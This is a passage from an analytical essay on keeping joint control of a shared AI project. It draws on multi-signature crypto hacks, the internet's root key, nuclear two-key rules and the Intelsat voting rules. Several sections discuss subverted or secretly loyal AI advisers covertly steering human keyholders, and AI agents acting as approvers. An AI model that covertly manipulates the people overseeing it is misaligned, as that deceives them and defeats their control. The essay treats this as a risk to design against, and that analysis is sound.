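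MacAskill's plan needs inspectors like those a complete ban would need, because its members must stop large training runs outside the project. But inspectors enforcing a complete ban would have no superintelligence of their own for anyone to seize. A state that gained control of them could still hide a secret project, which would have no close rivals if the ban had worked everywhere else.

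## Whether several keyholders are really independent

Joint approval assumes that capturing one keyholder doesn't help anyone capture the next. Suppose that an attacker has a 10% chance of gaining control of any one key, whether by theft, bribery or threats. If the five keyholders in a 3-of-5 scheme are independent, the chance that the attacker gets at least three keys is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

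If one party holds three of the keys, the attacker needs to capture only that party, so the chance is 10% again and the other two keyholders add no protection.

| Who holds the five keys | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| Five separate parties | 0.9% |
| One party with two keys, three parties with one each | 2.8% |
| One party with three keys, two parties with one each | 10% |
| Five separate parties, plus a 1% chance that a single event captures them all | 1.8% |

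The event in the last row could be a flaw in software that all five keyholders use. Raising the threshold hardly helps against it. A 5-of-5 rule would cut the risk from separate captures to 0.001%, but the total would still be about 1%.

An analyst therefore has to count only the parties that are really separate. Wu and colleagues treat machines as under common control if they share an administrator, software updates or a key owner, or if they are open to the same break-in. By this test, machines on different continents can count as a single keyholder.

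### Ronin: nine keys, one company

Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through the Ronin Bridge, where each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine *validators*, computers that check and sign transactions. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, a surge of users in November 2021 led Sky Mavis to ask for help from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran a fifth validator. The DAO let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on its behalf. They ended the arrangement in December, but nobody withdrew the permission.

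The formal rule still required five of nine approvals, but Sky Mavis could now meet it alone, and so could anyone who took over its systems. On 23 March 2022 attackers took over those systems and stole 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* values the theft at $625 million. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals and discovered the theft six days later, when a user complained of being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI later blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group.

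The leftover permission was an obvious mistake, but most of the protection was already gone before Sky Mavis asked for help. If nine separate parties each held one key and each had a 10% chance of being captured, an attacker would get five keys about 0.09% of the time. Putting four of the keys in one company raises that chance to 4.1%, and the leftover permission raises it to 10%.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight of nine. That made theft harder, but it also meant that any two validators could block withdrawals, even just by being slow. Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause of the theft. It soon had 11, and planned 21 within three months and eventually more than 100.

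More validators help only if different parties run them. A company with 11 of 21 validators could meet a simple majority rule alone, as Sky Mavis could with five of nine. Ronin's plan to require human involvement in very large withdrawals was useful no matter who ran the validators. An expiry date on the DAO's permission would also have helped. A charter for shared AI could require an expiry date whenever one member lets another sign on its behalf.

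### Bybit: three signers, one screen

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost a large store of ether held in an offline wallet, even though its keyholders kept control of their keys. At least three people had to approve each transfer, as Rivas, Santos and Sanz explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025). Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) gives the rule as three of six signers and presumes that all of them were Bybit staff.

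On 21 February 2025, Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the exchange's own wallets. The exchange's first public message, quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), said their screens had shown the correct address. But the transaction they signed gave attackers control of the whole wallet. In a fuller statement, Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than $1.5 billion, which made it the largest cryptocurrency theft at the time.

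The signatures were valid, and Bybit said two forensic firms found no sign of a break-in to its own systems. The attackers had compromised Safe{Wallet}, the outside service Bybit used to prepare and approve transfers. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) confirmed that the disguised transaction came from Safe{Wallet}, and again named the Lazarus Group.

Safe{Wallet} controlled what the signers saw, though it was not one of them. Wu and colleagues call the power to produce or suppress the official account of an operation *evidence authority*. They treat it as separate from the power to act, unless a later action depends on that account. Every approval at Bybit depended on such an account. A 6-of-6 rule would probably have failed too, because the other three signers would have looked at the same false description. Ministers from five countries could be misled in the same way if they all relied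 on one dashboard, run by the host state, to learn what a training run was for.

The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* lists checks that could have caught the problem. The signers could have previewed the transaction's effect or verified it without relying on Safe{Wallet}'s screen. A delay on large withdrawals would have given Bybit time to notice and freeze the funds. Bybit moved most of its money out of Safe{Wallet} the same day. The Safe{Wallet} team rebuilt its systems and promised to lead an industry effort to make transactions easier to verify.

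Another problem was that the few signatures needed for a routine payment were enough to transfer control of the wallet. If changing who controls a system takes more approvals and a waiting period, someone who disguises such a change as a routine request won't get enough approvals.

### The internet's root key

The best-known success is the key that protects the domain name system, the directory computers use to turn website names into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers detect forged entries in the directory, and those signatures all depend on this one *root key*. PTI, an affiliate of the non-profit organisation that coordinates the directory, ICANN, operates the key.

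IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to take part before anyone can use the key. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, PTI (which runs IANA for ICANN) or Verisign (which maintains the root of the directory). The two sites, in Virginia and California, each have their own seven officers. Another seven people hold shares of a recovery key, and any five of them can restore it. The 21 keyholders named in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* come from 17 countries, and no two officers at the same site come from the same country.

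They use the key in a ceremony, usually four times a year. In *Root KSK Management in 2020*, Davies (2020), who ran the IANA services, describes a step-by-step script, a public video stream, and a chance for people to interrupt if something worries them. Anyone can inspect the software. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a keyholder explains that outsiders attend so that the public can trust the result. Bybit's signers relied on one supplier's screen, whereas people from several organisations at a ceremony know what should happen next and can catch a mistake.

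IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 60 ceremonies from June 2010 to February 2026. In January 2026, IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without an exception. Japan's domain registry, JPRS, says in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that ICANN switched to a new root key on schedule in October 2026, although it was looking into reports of problems with some systems.

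Even so, the outside officers don't have a true veto. In April 2020 the pandemic stopped most of them from travelling. Davies wrote that dispersing people around the world to prevent collusion is "basically your worst enemy" in such a crisis. According to ICANN's *Minutes* (2020), skipping the ceremony would have caused widespread failures across the internet that July. Four of the seven officers therefore sent their credentials to four stand-ins in Los Angeles. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that the stand-ins were different members of ICANN's own staff, and that only seven people would be in the room. They signed nine months of material instead of three, while the officers watched by video and could object.

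The officers had agreed to this, but ICANN might have managed without them. According to its minutes, ICANN designed the sites to allow staff-only ceremonies in a disaster, and an internal ICANN committee approves the procedures. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes that hold the credentials if the officers can't attend in time, as long as they film it. By Wu and colleagues' method, that emergency route makes ICANN and its affiliate a minimal sufficient coalition. Both sites are also in the United States, so one government could close them.

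The officers can make misuse hard to hide. João Luis Silva Damas, an officer from 2010 to 2025, described their role as providing accountability on the internet's behalf. Davies says that the design mainly guards against *undetected* access, because the operator can replace a key it knows someone has compromised. This aim is sensible for a key that ICANN can replace, but poor for AI model weights, since nobody can recall a copy. The root key is also less tempting to steal than $1.5 billion in ether, so its clean record is weak evidence that such a scheme would hold up if the prize were control of the most powerful AI.

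### The nuclear two-person rule

The United States uses a *two-person rule* to stop any one member of its armed forces from misusing a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present wherever someone could tamper with a weapon, and each must be able to recognise when the other does something wrong. In an underground launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a crew in a second centre must do the same before any missile can launch.

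This protects well against a lone officer who is disturbed, disloyal or mistaken. But the officers check only that an order is authentic, and the president can give an authentic order alone. The president would normally consult the defence secretary and military commanders, but doesn't need their agreement or Congress's. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

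Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that the military could refuse one, but when a senator asked what would happen next, he said he didn't know. If the president's order is the shared input to every later approval, four officers with four keys do not make four independent judgements about whether to start a nuclear war. Like Bybit's signers, they all rely on the same input, but the officers are supposed to trust it.

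There are serious reasons to let one person decide. A missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine much sooner, so the president might have only a few minutes to respond after the military confirmed an attack. If a second official had to agree, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing that official or cutting off communications. Sole authority also keeps the decision with an elected civilian. It began partly as a way to restrain the armed forces. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman stopped the army from dropping another atomic bomb without his express permission.

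The argument from speed is strongest when missiles are already on their way. It is much weaker when the president wants to use nuclear weapons first, since there would usually be time to ask somebody else. Most proposals for reform therefore concentrate on first use:

- Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have a bill that would bar a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised it.
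- Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two scholars at Columbia University, suggested in 2018 that the defence secretary should certify that an order was genuine and the attorney general that it was lawful.
- Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter proposed requiring the agreement of two people in the line of succession, such as the vice-president and the Speaker of the House.

These would give very different amounts of independence. The president can dismiss the defence secretary and the attorney general. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor that evening. A president can't dismiss the vice-president or the Speaker, and the Speaker may belong to the other party, so the third proposal is the best of the three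 at adding a separate judgement quickly. Asking Congress would add more judgements but take far longer.

Congress has not enacted any of these changes. Markey and Lieu first introduced their bill in 2016 and reintroduced it in 2025. So after about eighty years, the American system still has its strictest checks near the bottom of the chain of command and none that binds the person at the top. An AI company could easily end up in the same position if it required two engineers to approve every use of the model weights but let the chief executive order both of them to approve.

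### When keyholders share an AI adviser

Keyholders judging a complicated request, such as a plan for a training run, will probably ask an AI system to explain it. If they all ask the same system, they depend on it as Bybit's signers depended on Safe{Wallet}'s screen, and whoever controls the system can influence every vote.

Pistillo and colleagues report that people in one trial chose the option their AI agent was covertly promoting 86% of the time. If five keyholders each had an 86% chance of following a subverted adviser, at least three would follow it about 98% of the time. The 3-of-5 rule would do worse than a single person deciding alone, because three people would have to resist to block the action. A 5-of-5 rule would lower the figure to 47%. Keyholders who knew how much was at stake might be more sceptical than people in a trial, so these numbers show only how a threshold can magnify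 a shared bias.

It would help if each keyholder used a different developer's model, but five keyholders can't do this if there are only about three leading developers. Suppose that two keyholders use the first model, two use the second and one uses the third, and that each keyholder does what the model advises. Anyone who subverts two of the models then controls at least three votes, so the 3-of-5 rule has become a 2-of-3 rule. If each model has a 10% chance of being subverted, the risk of losing control is 2.8%, compared with 0.9% for five separate models. If three keyholders choose the same model, the risk is 10%.

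Even models from different developers may share mistakes, because distillation could pass a flaw from one to another. Joint approval would be safer if at least some keyholders had human experts who worked from the original documents, and if the party asking for approval never wrote the only summary.

### When AI agents hold the keys

There will be pressure to let AI agents approve requests as well. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 or so agents asked for one approval a day, one person working eight hours would have less than a second for each request. People can't give meaningful consent at that rate. Either they approve only the few most dangerous actions, or they rely on software for the rest.

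AI approvers could read every line of a long request at any hour, and they would not get tired of routine ones. However, five copies of one model are hardly five independent keyholders. A vote among the copies would reduce random slips, but an argument that deceived one copy would probably deceive the others, and a secret loyalty built into the model would be in all of them.

Under Wu and colleagues' test, five agents that one company runs and updates count as one party, even if they have separate names and signing keys. Agents from different developers would be better if separate organisations ran them and no single cloud company or administrator could alter them all.

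A more cautious arrangement would let AI reviewers block an action but never count their approval towards the threshold. If three of five people had to agree and any of several AI reviewers could block the request, a subverted reviewer could delay an action but not authorise one. The people would need a way to overrule a mistaken block, and that override should require at least as many human approvals as the action itself. Otherwise a request could become easier to approve after an AI reviewer had blocked it.

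## Whether a veto survives when the stronger partner wants it gone

Keyholders who judge independently may still be very unequal in power, and the strongest may tire of needing the others' approval. MacAskill's plan would make eight countries the weaker partners of the United States. Britain was in a similar position from 1943 to 1948, when it had a formal veto over American use of the atomic bomb. It gave up the veto without ever having used it.

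### How Britain got its veto

In the summer of 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in work on an atomic bomb. A government committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible and might take as little as two years. That October President Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that their countries run the work jointly, but Churchill took until December to answer and the projects stayed separate. By July 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was a "dwindling asset" that would soon be worth little in a merger.

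At the end of 1942 Roosevelt agreed to share only the atomic research that Britain could use during the war. Britain considered building a bomb alone, but its planners thought this would take 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel and up to five years. The Americans wanted help from a few British scientists, though they could probably have managed without it. Britain's strongest leverage was that Roosevelt had personally promised Churchill full cooperation, and an adviser told Roosevelt he had to keep his word.

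Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on 19 August. They promised that their countries would never use the bomb against each other, and would not use it against third parties "without each other's consent". Neither country would pass information to anyone else unless the other agreed. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Britain also let the US president decide its share of any postwar commercial benefits.

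The consent clause bound both countries equally, but only the United States was building bombs, so in practice it gave Britain a veto. The agreement had no expiry date, no procedure for leaving and no penalty for breaking it. The two leaders also kept it secret, so Congress neither knew about it nor approved it.

### Consent to Hiroshima

*Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes Britain's consent to the bomb's use against Japan as routine paperwork. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, who represented Britain on the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need its views. Churchill and Anderson discussed the form of the consent, and Churchill initialled the text on 1 July. Wilson delivered it at the Pentagon three days later. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), the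 committee "took note" that the two governments had agreed to use the weapon. The consent covered all of Japan, so the Americans did not have to ask again before bombing Nagasaki, and would not have had to ask before bombing a third city.

Historians disagree about why Britain consented so readily. Its official historians, John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, argue that the British knew they were too weak to affect the decision and hoped that agreeing quickly would help them get cooperation after the war. Martin Sherwin and Barton Bernstein put more weight on Churchill's wish to have the bomb as a deterrent to the Soviet Union.

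Hymans objects that both accounts treat Britain as if its officials all agreed. Anderson had reservations, and so did Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, and the ambassador in Washington, Lord Halifax. On his own initiative, Halifax suggested to the US secretary of war that the Japanese be given 48 hours' warning. But Churchill refused to brief the full cabinet or the chiefs of staff. When Anderson asked to tell more people, Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Clement Attlee, who became prime minister eleven days before Hiroshima, had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

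One man therefore controlled Britain's veto, and he wanted the same thing as the Americans. Nobody knows whether the Americans would have respected a refusal. A country's vote in a joint AI project could mean just as little if its leader hid the project's work from the rest of the government.

### How the veto lapsed

After Japan surrendered, the Americans had working bombs and the factories to make more, and no longer needed British scientists. In November 1945 President Truman, Attlee and Canada's prime minister signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". Negotiators also drafted terms that would have required the United States and Britain only to consult each other before using the bomb, but the governments never completed the agreement.

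Truman and Attlee soon disagreed about what they had signed. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a summary for the State Department, Attlee thought the statement entitled Britain to American help with its own atomic programme. Truman replied that it covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant anything more.

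Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act, without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. The Act stopped almost all sharing of atomic information with other countries, including Britain. In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb.

The consent clause remained in force, and Britain now had uranium ore that the United States badly needed. Since July 1946 the two countries had split new ore equally, much of it from the Belgian Congo, and Britain's share piled up because it had no large plants yet. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, reports that American plants could run at only a fraction of their capacity without the ore that was in Britain or due to go there.

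In May 1947 Dean Acheson of the State Department told Congress's atomic energy committee about the clause. Two senior members, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were outraged that another country had a veto over America's most powerful weapon. They wanted Britain to give up its share of the Congo ore in return for financial aid. The State Department decided to keep the ore and the aid separate because it feared an outcry if such a trade became known.

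*Memorandum of Conversation*, a November 1947 note by US defence secretary Forrestal, lists the American aims for the talks, which included scrapping the consent clause and moving most of Britain's 3,250 tons of uranium to Canada. Senator Vandenberg was still threatening to propose conditions on aid to Britain if the talks did not achieve these aims. In *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, Lovett (1947) wanted the British foreign secretary to know that the talks were urgent, because the dispute could otherwise enter the congressional debate on aid to Europe.

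The talks opened on 10 December. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) show Robert Lovett telling the British that the governments should try to get the wartime agreements "out of the way". Four weeks later they agreed on a *modus vivendi*, a practical arrangement. The United States would receive all the Congo's uranium for two years, and could draw on Britain's stockpile if it needed more. Britain would get information in nine areas, including health and safety and the design of some reactors. The National Security Council's *Staff Study* (1952) quotes the sentence that ended the veto by making earlier atomic agreements, with a few exceptions, "null and of no effect". *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation* (Jones, 2011) quotes Lovett's later remark that ending the veto was one of the main reasons for the deal.

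American pressure only partly explains why Britain gave way. Early in 1947, before Congress knew about the clause and before anyone had proposed the Marshall Plan, the British diplomat Roger Makins told Acheson he saw no objection to dropping it as part of a larger settlement. Britain seems to have valued information more than the veto, which was probably sensible. Withholding uranium could limit how many more bombs the Americans made, but it could not stop Truman from using one he already had. Britain also needed dollars at least as much as the United States needed ore.

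Britain got less information in return for giving up its veto than it had wanted, as Arneson acknowledges. By June 1948 Lewis Strauss, one of the five US atomic energy commissioners, was challenging the exchange of information because British reactors were going to make plutonium. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs and Congress had changed the law.

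### A spoken promise and a set of airfields

In late 1950 Truman's remarks to reporters gave the impression that he might use the bomb in the Korean War, and Attlee flew to Washington. Jessup (1950) notes in *Memorandum for the Record* that Truman told Attlee he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, Truman said no, because if a man's word wasn't any good, writing it down wouldn't make it any better.

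Truman's promise to Attlee lasted a day. His advisers reminded him how angry the veto had made Congress, and in the public statement he expressed only a desire to keep Attlee informed. American officials later asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own files.

Britain did better with its airfields, which American bombers needed to reach the Soviet Union. In January 1952 the two governments publicly reaffirmed that using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". This covered much less than the 1943 clause, since it didn't apply to bombers that took off from elsewhere, but Britain controlled the land the bases were on. Jones adds that the Americans refused to promise formal consultation on the bomb, but that their need for allies in a general war gave British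 views some restraining influence.

### Two keys for one missile

The Thor missiles gave Britain a physical veto. Under an agreement of February 1958, the United States supplied 60 of these nuclear missiles, and the Royal Air Force operated them from 20 sites in England. A British officer's key launched the missile and an American officer's key armed its warhead, so neither country could use the missiles for a nuclear strike without the other.

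To launch a Thor missile from England without the other's consent, either country would have had to seize equipment the other held. British crews worked at every site, so they would probably have noticed an American attempt immediately. But Britain's key could block only the 60 Thors. The United States had roughly 20,000 nuclear weapons in total around 1960, so it could still have started a nuclear war without British consent.

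The stronger partner could also end the veto by giving up the missile. Crews had to fuel Thor above ground, which made it an easy target, and by 1962 the United States had better missiles at home. It told Britain that it would stop supporting Thor in 1964, and Britain retired its last Thor missiles in 1963. A veto over one AI model could end the same way once the host had trained a better model elsewhere.

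Britain could have regained a second key when American cruise missiles arrived in 1983. Margaret Thatcher's government said this would require buying the missiles, and relied instead on the "joint decision" understanding.

### Locks that one side controls

The United States also stationed nuclear weapons with other NATO allies. In December 1960 visiting members of Congress found American bombs loaded on allied aircraft that were ready to take off, with little more than a lone American sentry to stop them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as *permissive action links*, for weapons stationed with NATO forces. Nobody could arm a locked weapon without the code, and later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

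Unlike the Thor keys, these locks did not give an ally shared control, because the Americans kept the codes. The ally could still refuse the use of its pilots or airfields. But the Americans also had the bomb, and could in principle move it to one of their own aircraft.

| Arrangement | What the weaker partner could physically stop | What the stronger partner could still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement: a veto on paper | Nothing | Use any of its bombs |
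| Thor: each side has a key | The launch of 60 missiles | Use its other weapons, or withdraw support for the missiles |
| Coded locks: one side has the code | The use of its own aircraft and bases | Refuse the code, or move the bombs elsewhere |

A lock that only the owner can open is valuable when the host is unreliable. During a failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut the outside power to Incirlik air base, where the United States was thought to keep about 50 nuclear bombs, and then arrested the base's Turkish commander. A hostile government might have seized the bombs, but their locks would have made them hard to set off. Sealed AI chips could similarly protect a model on foreign soil. If only one state could authorise their use, however, its partners would host the chips but have no say in their use.

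People who dislike a lock can also make it useless without removing it. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that for years the Air Force set the codes on its own Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, so that the locks would not delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

### A jointly crewed fleet

In 1963 the Kennedy administration began promoting a more ambitious plan, the *Multilateral Force*. NATO members would jointly own 25 surface ships, each carrying eight Polaris nuclear missiles, and every crew would include sailors from at least three countries. The main purpose was to give West Germany a share in nuclear defence without giving it bombs of its own. No government could easily order a ship home, because much of the crew would be foreign.

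Sailors from seven countries served together on an American destroyer in 1964 and 1965, and the experiment went fairly well. But the governments couldn't agree on who would decide to fire the shared fleet's missiles. The United States insisted on a veto, and critics asked why allies should pay for missiles they could use only with American permission. Giving up the veto would have required Congress to change the law, and the Soviet Union strongly objected to anything that might give West Germany a say in firing nuclear weapons. Requiring every major member to agree would also have made an enemy doubt that the fleet would ever fire.

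France rejected the plan, and Britain, which had its own bombs, proposed a different force. President Johnson stopped pushing for the fleet at the end of 1964, and it never sailed. NATO instead set up a Nuclear Planning Group, in which allies discuss nuclear policy but have no veto over American weapons. Mixed crews might likewise make a joint AI data centre harder for one state to seize, but they would not settle who could approve a training run.

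### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, while the Quebec Agreement was still in force, the United States also proposed an international atomic energy authority. Its representative at the United Nations, the financier Bernard Baruch, said the authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, including uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No state, not even a permanent member of the Security Council, could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

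The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. It proposed banning the bomb first and destroying all stocks within three months of the treaty's ratification, according to a declassified American summary that the advocacy group ICAAD has posted online. It also insisted on keeping its Security Council veto over any system of control. In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the main American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and in May 1948 the commission reported an impasse. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

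The order of the steps was probably the hardest problem. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. Truman had little room to compromise. Time's *International Safety in a Package* reported that Vandenberg had already won his promise to release no atomic secrets until a full security system was in place. Stalin was determined to have a bomb and was unlikely to let an authority with an American-leaning majority run Soviet mines and factories.

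Baruch's rule against vetoes made the plan easier for Moscow to reject and may have gained little. If a great power had broken the treaty, the others would have had to decide whether to go to war with it, whatever the voting rules allowed.

Baruch based his plan on an American report by Acheson and David Lilienthal, which relied less on punishment than his plan did. It proposed spreading the authority's plants among many countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know, and the others would have similar plants. MacAskill's project would put at least half of its data centres in the United States, so a seizure there would leave the partners well behind.

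### What makes a veto last

The United States needed both Britain's uranium and its airfields, but only the airfields gave Britain a way to stop a particular attack. A partner in an AI project should therefore ask whether it controls something necessary for the use it wants to prevent. A country that makes parts for new chips can slow the training of the next model, but cannot stop the host from running the current one on chips it already has.

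The weaker partner also needs early notice that its veto is in danger. Britain had its own people at the Thor missile sites. The two governments did at least negotiate over the 1943 clause before the Americans cancelled it, but they did so in secret, so citizens and other allies had no chance to object. The British public learned of the clause only in 1954, when Churchill read it out in Parliament. Publishing a charter, and requiring a waiting period before anyone can change it, would give citizens and other allies a chance to object.

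Notice is useful only to a partner that can respond. Britain's main response was to build its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952, almost six years after deciding to make one. Britain could safely wait that long because the United States was friendly and was not about to use its lead against it.

Partners in an AI project might have far less time. If automated research made progress ten times faster, and the partners needed two years to build a rival project, the leader would make twenty years of progress at the old pace in that time. The partners would need a response ready in advance, either their own chips and researchers or a way to disable the shared system that the host could not quickly bypass. MacAskill's kill switches are meant to give them such a way to disable it.

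Copying makes a veto over an AI model harder to preserve. The Americans could not have duplicated a Thor missile by looking at it, but a host that copies a model's weights during one approved use can then run the model without its partners' keys. Giving every partner a full copy would stop the host from shutting them out, but would also let each of them use the model alone. Everyone would know the agreement had been broken if a bomb exploded, but a host might run a copied model for months without its partners noticing.

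In one respect, a lasting veto is more feasible for AI than it was for the bomb, because an AI system has to keep running to be useful. Britain could not take back its consent once the bombs had fallen. Under rules that expire, like those proposed for flexHEGs, the host of an AI system would have to keep asking for consent.

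## Whether jointly owned organisations stay joint

Britain's veto over the atomic bomb depended on a secret promise between two governments. A consortium has a published charter, shares and voting rules, which a dominant member should find harder to discard. MacAskill based his plan for an AI project on Intelsat, the closest precedent that supporters of such a project offer. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and two European uranium companies also remained jointly owned by several countries for decades, though one small shareholder got far less than it had paid for.

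### Intelsat's voting rules

In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States signed an interim agreement with Canada, Australia, Japan and much of western Europe. The members owned the satellites and held votes in proportion to what they paid. COMSAT cast the American votes and managed the system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar, explains that the shares followed estimates of each country's international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, counted too, which raised the American share.

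MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists it as 61.0%, which must be right because the listed shares then add up to exactly 100%. Later members could take up to 17% in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could fall to 83% of 61%, or 50.6%. If it had started at 60.1%, it could have fallen to 49.9%, and the United States would have lost its majority.

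The United States held 61% of the votes, so it could settle ordinary questions alone, and the other members could pass nothing without it. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of partners with another 12.5% of the votes. These decisions included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the price of using the system and COMSAT's fee for managing it.

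The European countries had 30.5% of the votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%. If all the European countries opposed a proposal, the United States could get only 8.5 of the 12.5 points it needed from other members. Europe could therefore indefinitely block decisions on prices, COMSAT's fee and most other important matters. But for the satellites, budgets, contracts and launches needed to get the first global system working, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. The United States could then go ahead with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, so Europe could only delay these decisions.

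| Partners voting with the United States | Their votes | Enough at once (12.5%)? | Enough after 60 days (8.5%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | No | Yes |
| Britain | 8.4% | No | No |
| France and West Germany | 12.2% | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5% | Yes | Yes |

The United States had insisted on bringing in Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to Europe, and the thresholds suited that purpose exactly. The quorum was also the largest member's votes plus 8.5%, which the three countries held between them, so a European boycott would not have stopped a meeting. However, the United States needed all three, and Japan could have blocked a decision by siding with Europe, even with only 2% of the votes.

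New members could also have helped the United States overrule every other founder. Once they held the full 17%, they alone could have supplied the 12.5% it needed, even for decisions that Europe could originally block. MacAskill's draft treaty has a similar weakness, because later buyers of shares could help the United States outvote its eight original partners. Forethought reports that Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, so they seldom tested its voting rules.

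### Why the United States gave up its majority

The United States could have built the satellite system alone. It had a long technological lead, and COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed the interim agreement. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology.

The US government wanted partners anyway, mostly for political reasons. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and a shared network that reached poor countries would win more friends there than one the Americans imposed. Officials expected that without government action, the telephone company AT&T would build a monopoly that served only rich countries. The United States also needed some practical help, because other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies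 gave each country one vote.

The early terms were uneven because the United States was in a hurry. It negotiated with a few allies and kept the United Nations out, partly because poorer countries would have wanted equal votes. The agreement was signed only two years after the act of Congress, and by 1969 the satellites covered every continent. In return for its early dominance, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement under which every member would help decide policy.

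MacAskill and Hadshar think this was a good trade for the United States. Everyone expected Europe's technology to catch up, so the United States would probably have lost influence anyway. It cared most about the early decisions, especially the use of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. Later votes mattered less to it once those decisions had gone its way.

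The United States was slow to keep the promise. The interim agreement set a target of 1 January 1970 but stayed in force until another agreement replaced it, so the member with the majority lost nothing by waiting. American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. At the conference on permanent terms, one of the *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) argued that COMSAT had acted effectively on Intelsat's behalf and could continue to do so.

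The other members eventually got most of what they wanted. The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973, after two thirds of the member states accepted it, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981). The agreement capped the American share of the vote at 40%, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT had to hand over management to Intelsat itself by 1979, and members could set up regional systems, which the interim rules had not allowed.

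The United States had 40% of the votes on Intelsat's new board, but it needed at least three other governors on its side to block a measure. Its votes alone could have prevented a two-thirds majority, but a measure could also pass if all but three governors supported it, however few votes those supporters held. MacAskill's plan has no such rule and gives the United States an absolute veto over major decisions.

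Even with fewer votes, the United States could weaken Intelsat from outside. In 1965 the US government had barred American launches of rival communications satellites, and for years Europe had no suitable rocket of its own. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. European regional satellites took some of Intelsat's business, as did transatlantic fibre-optic cables from 1988. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to court poor countries with cheap satellite links, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

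### How much of this applies to AI

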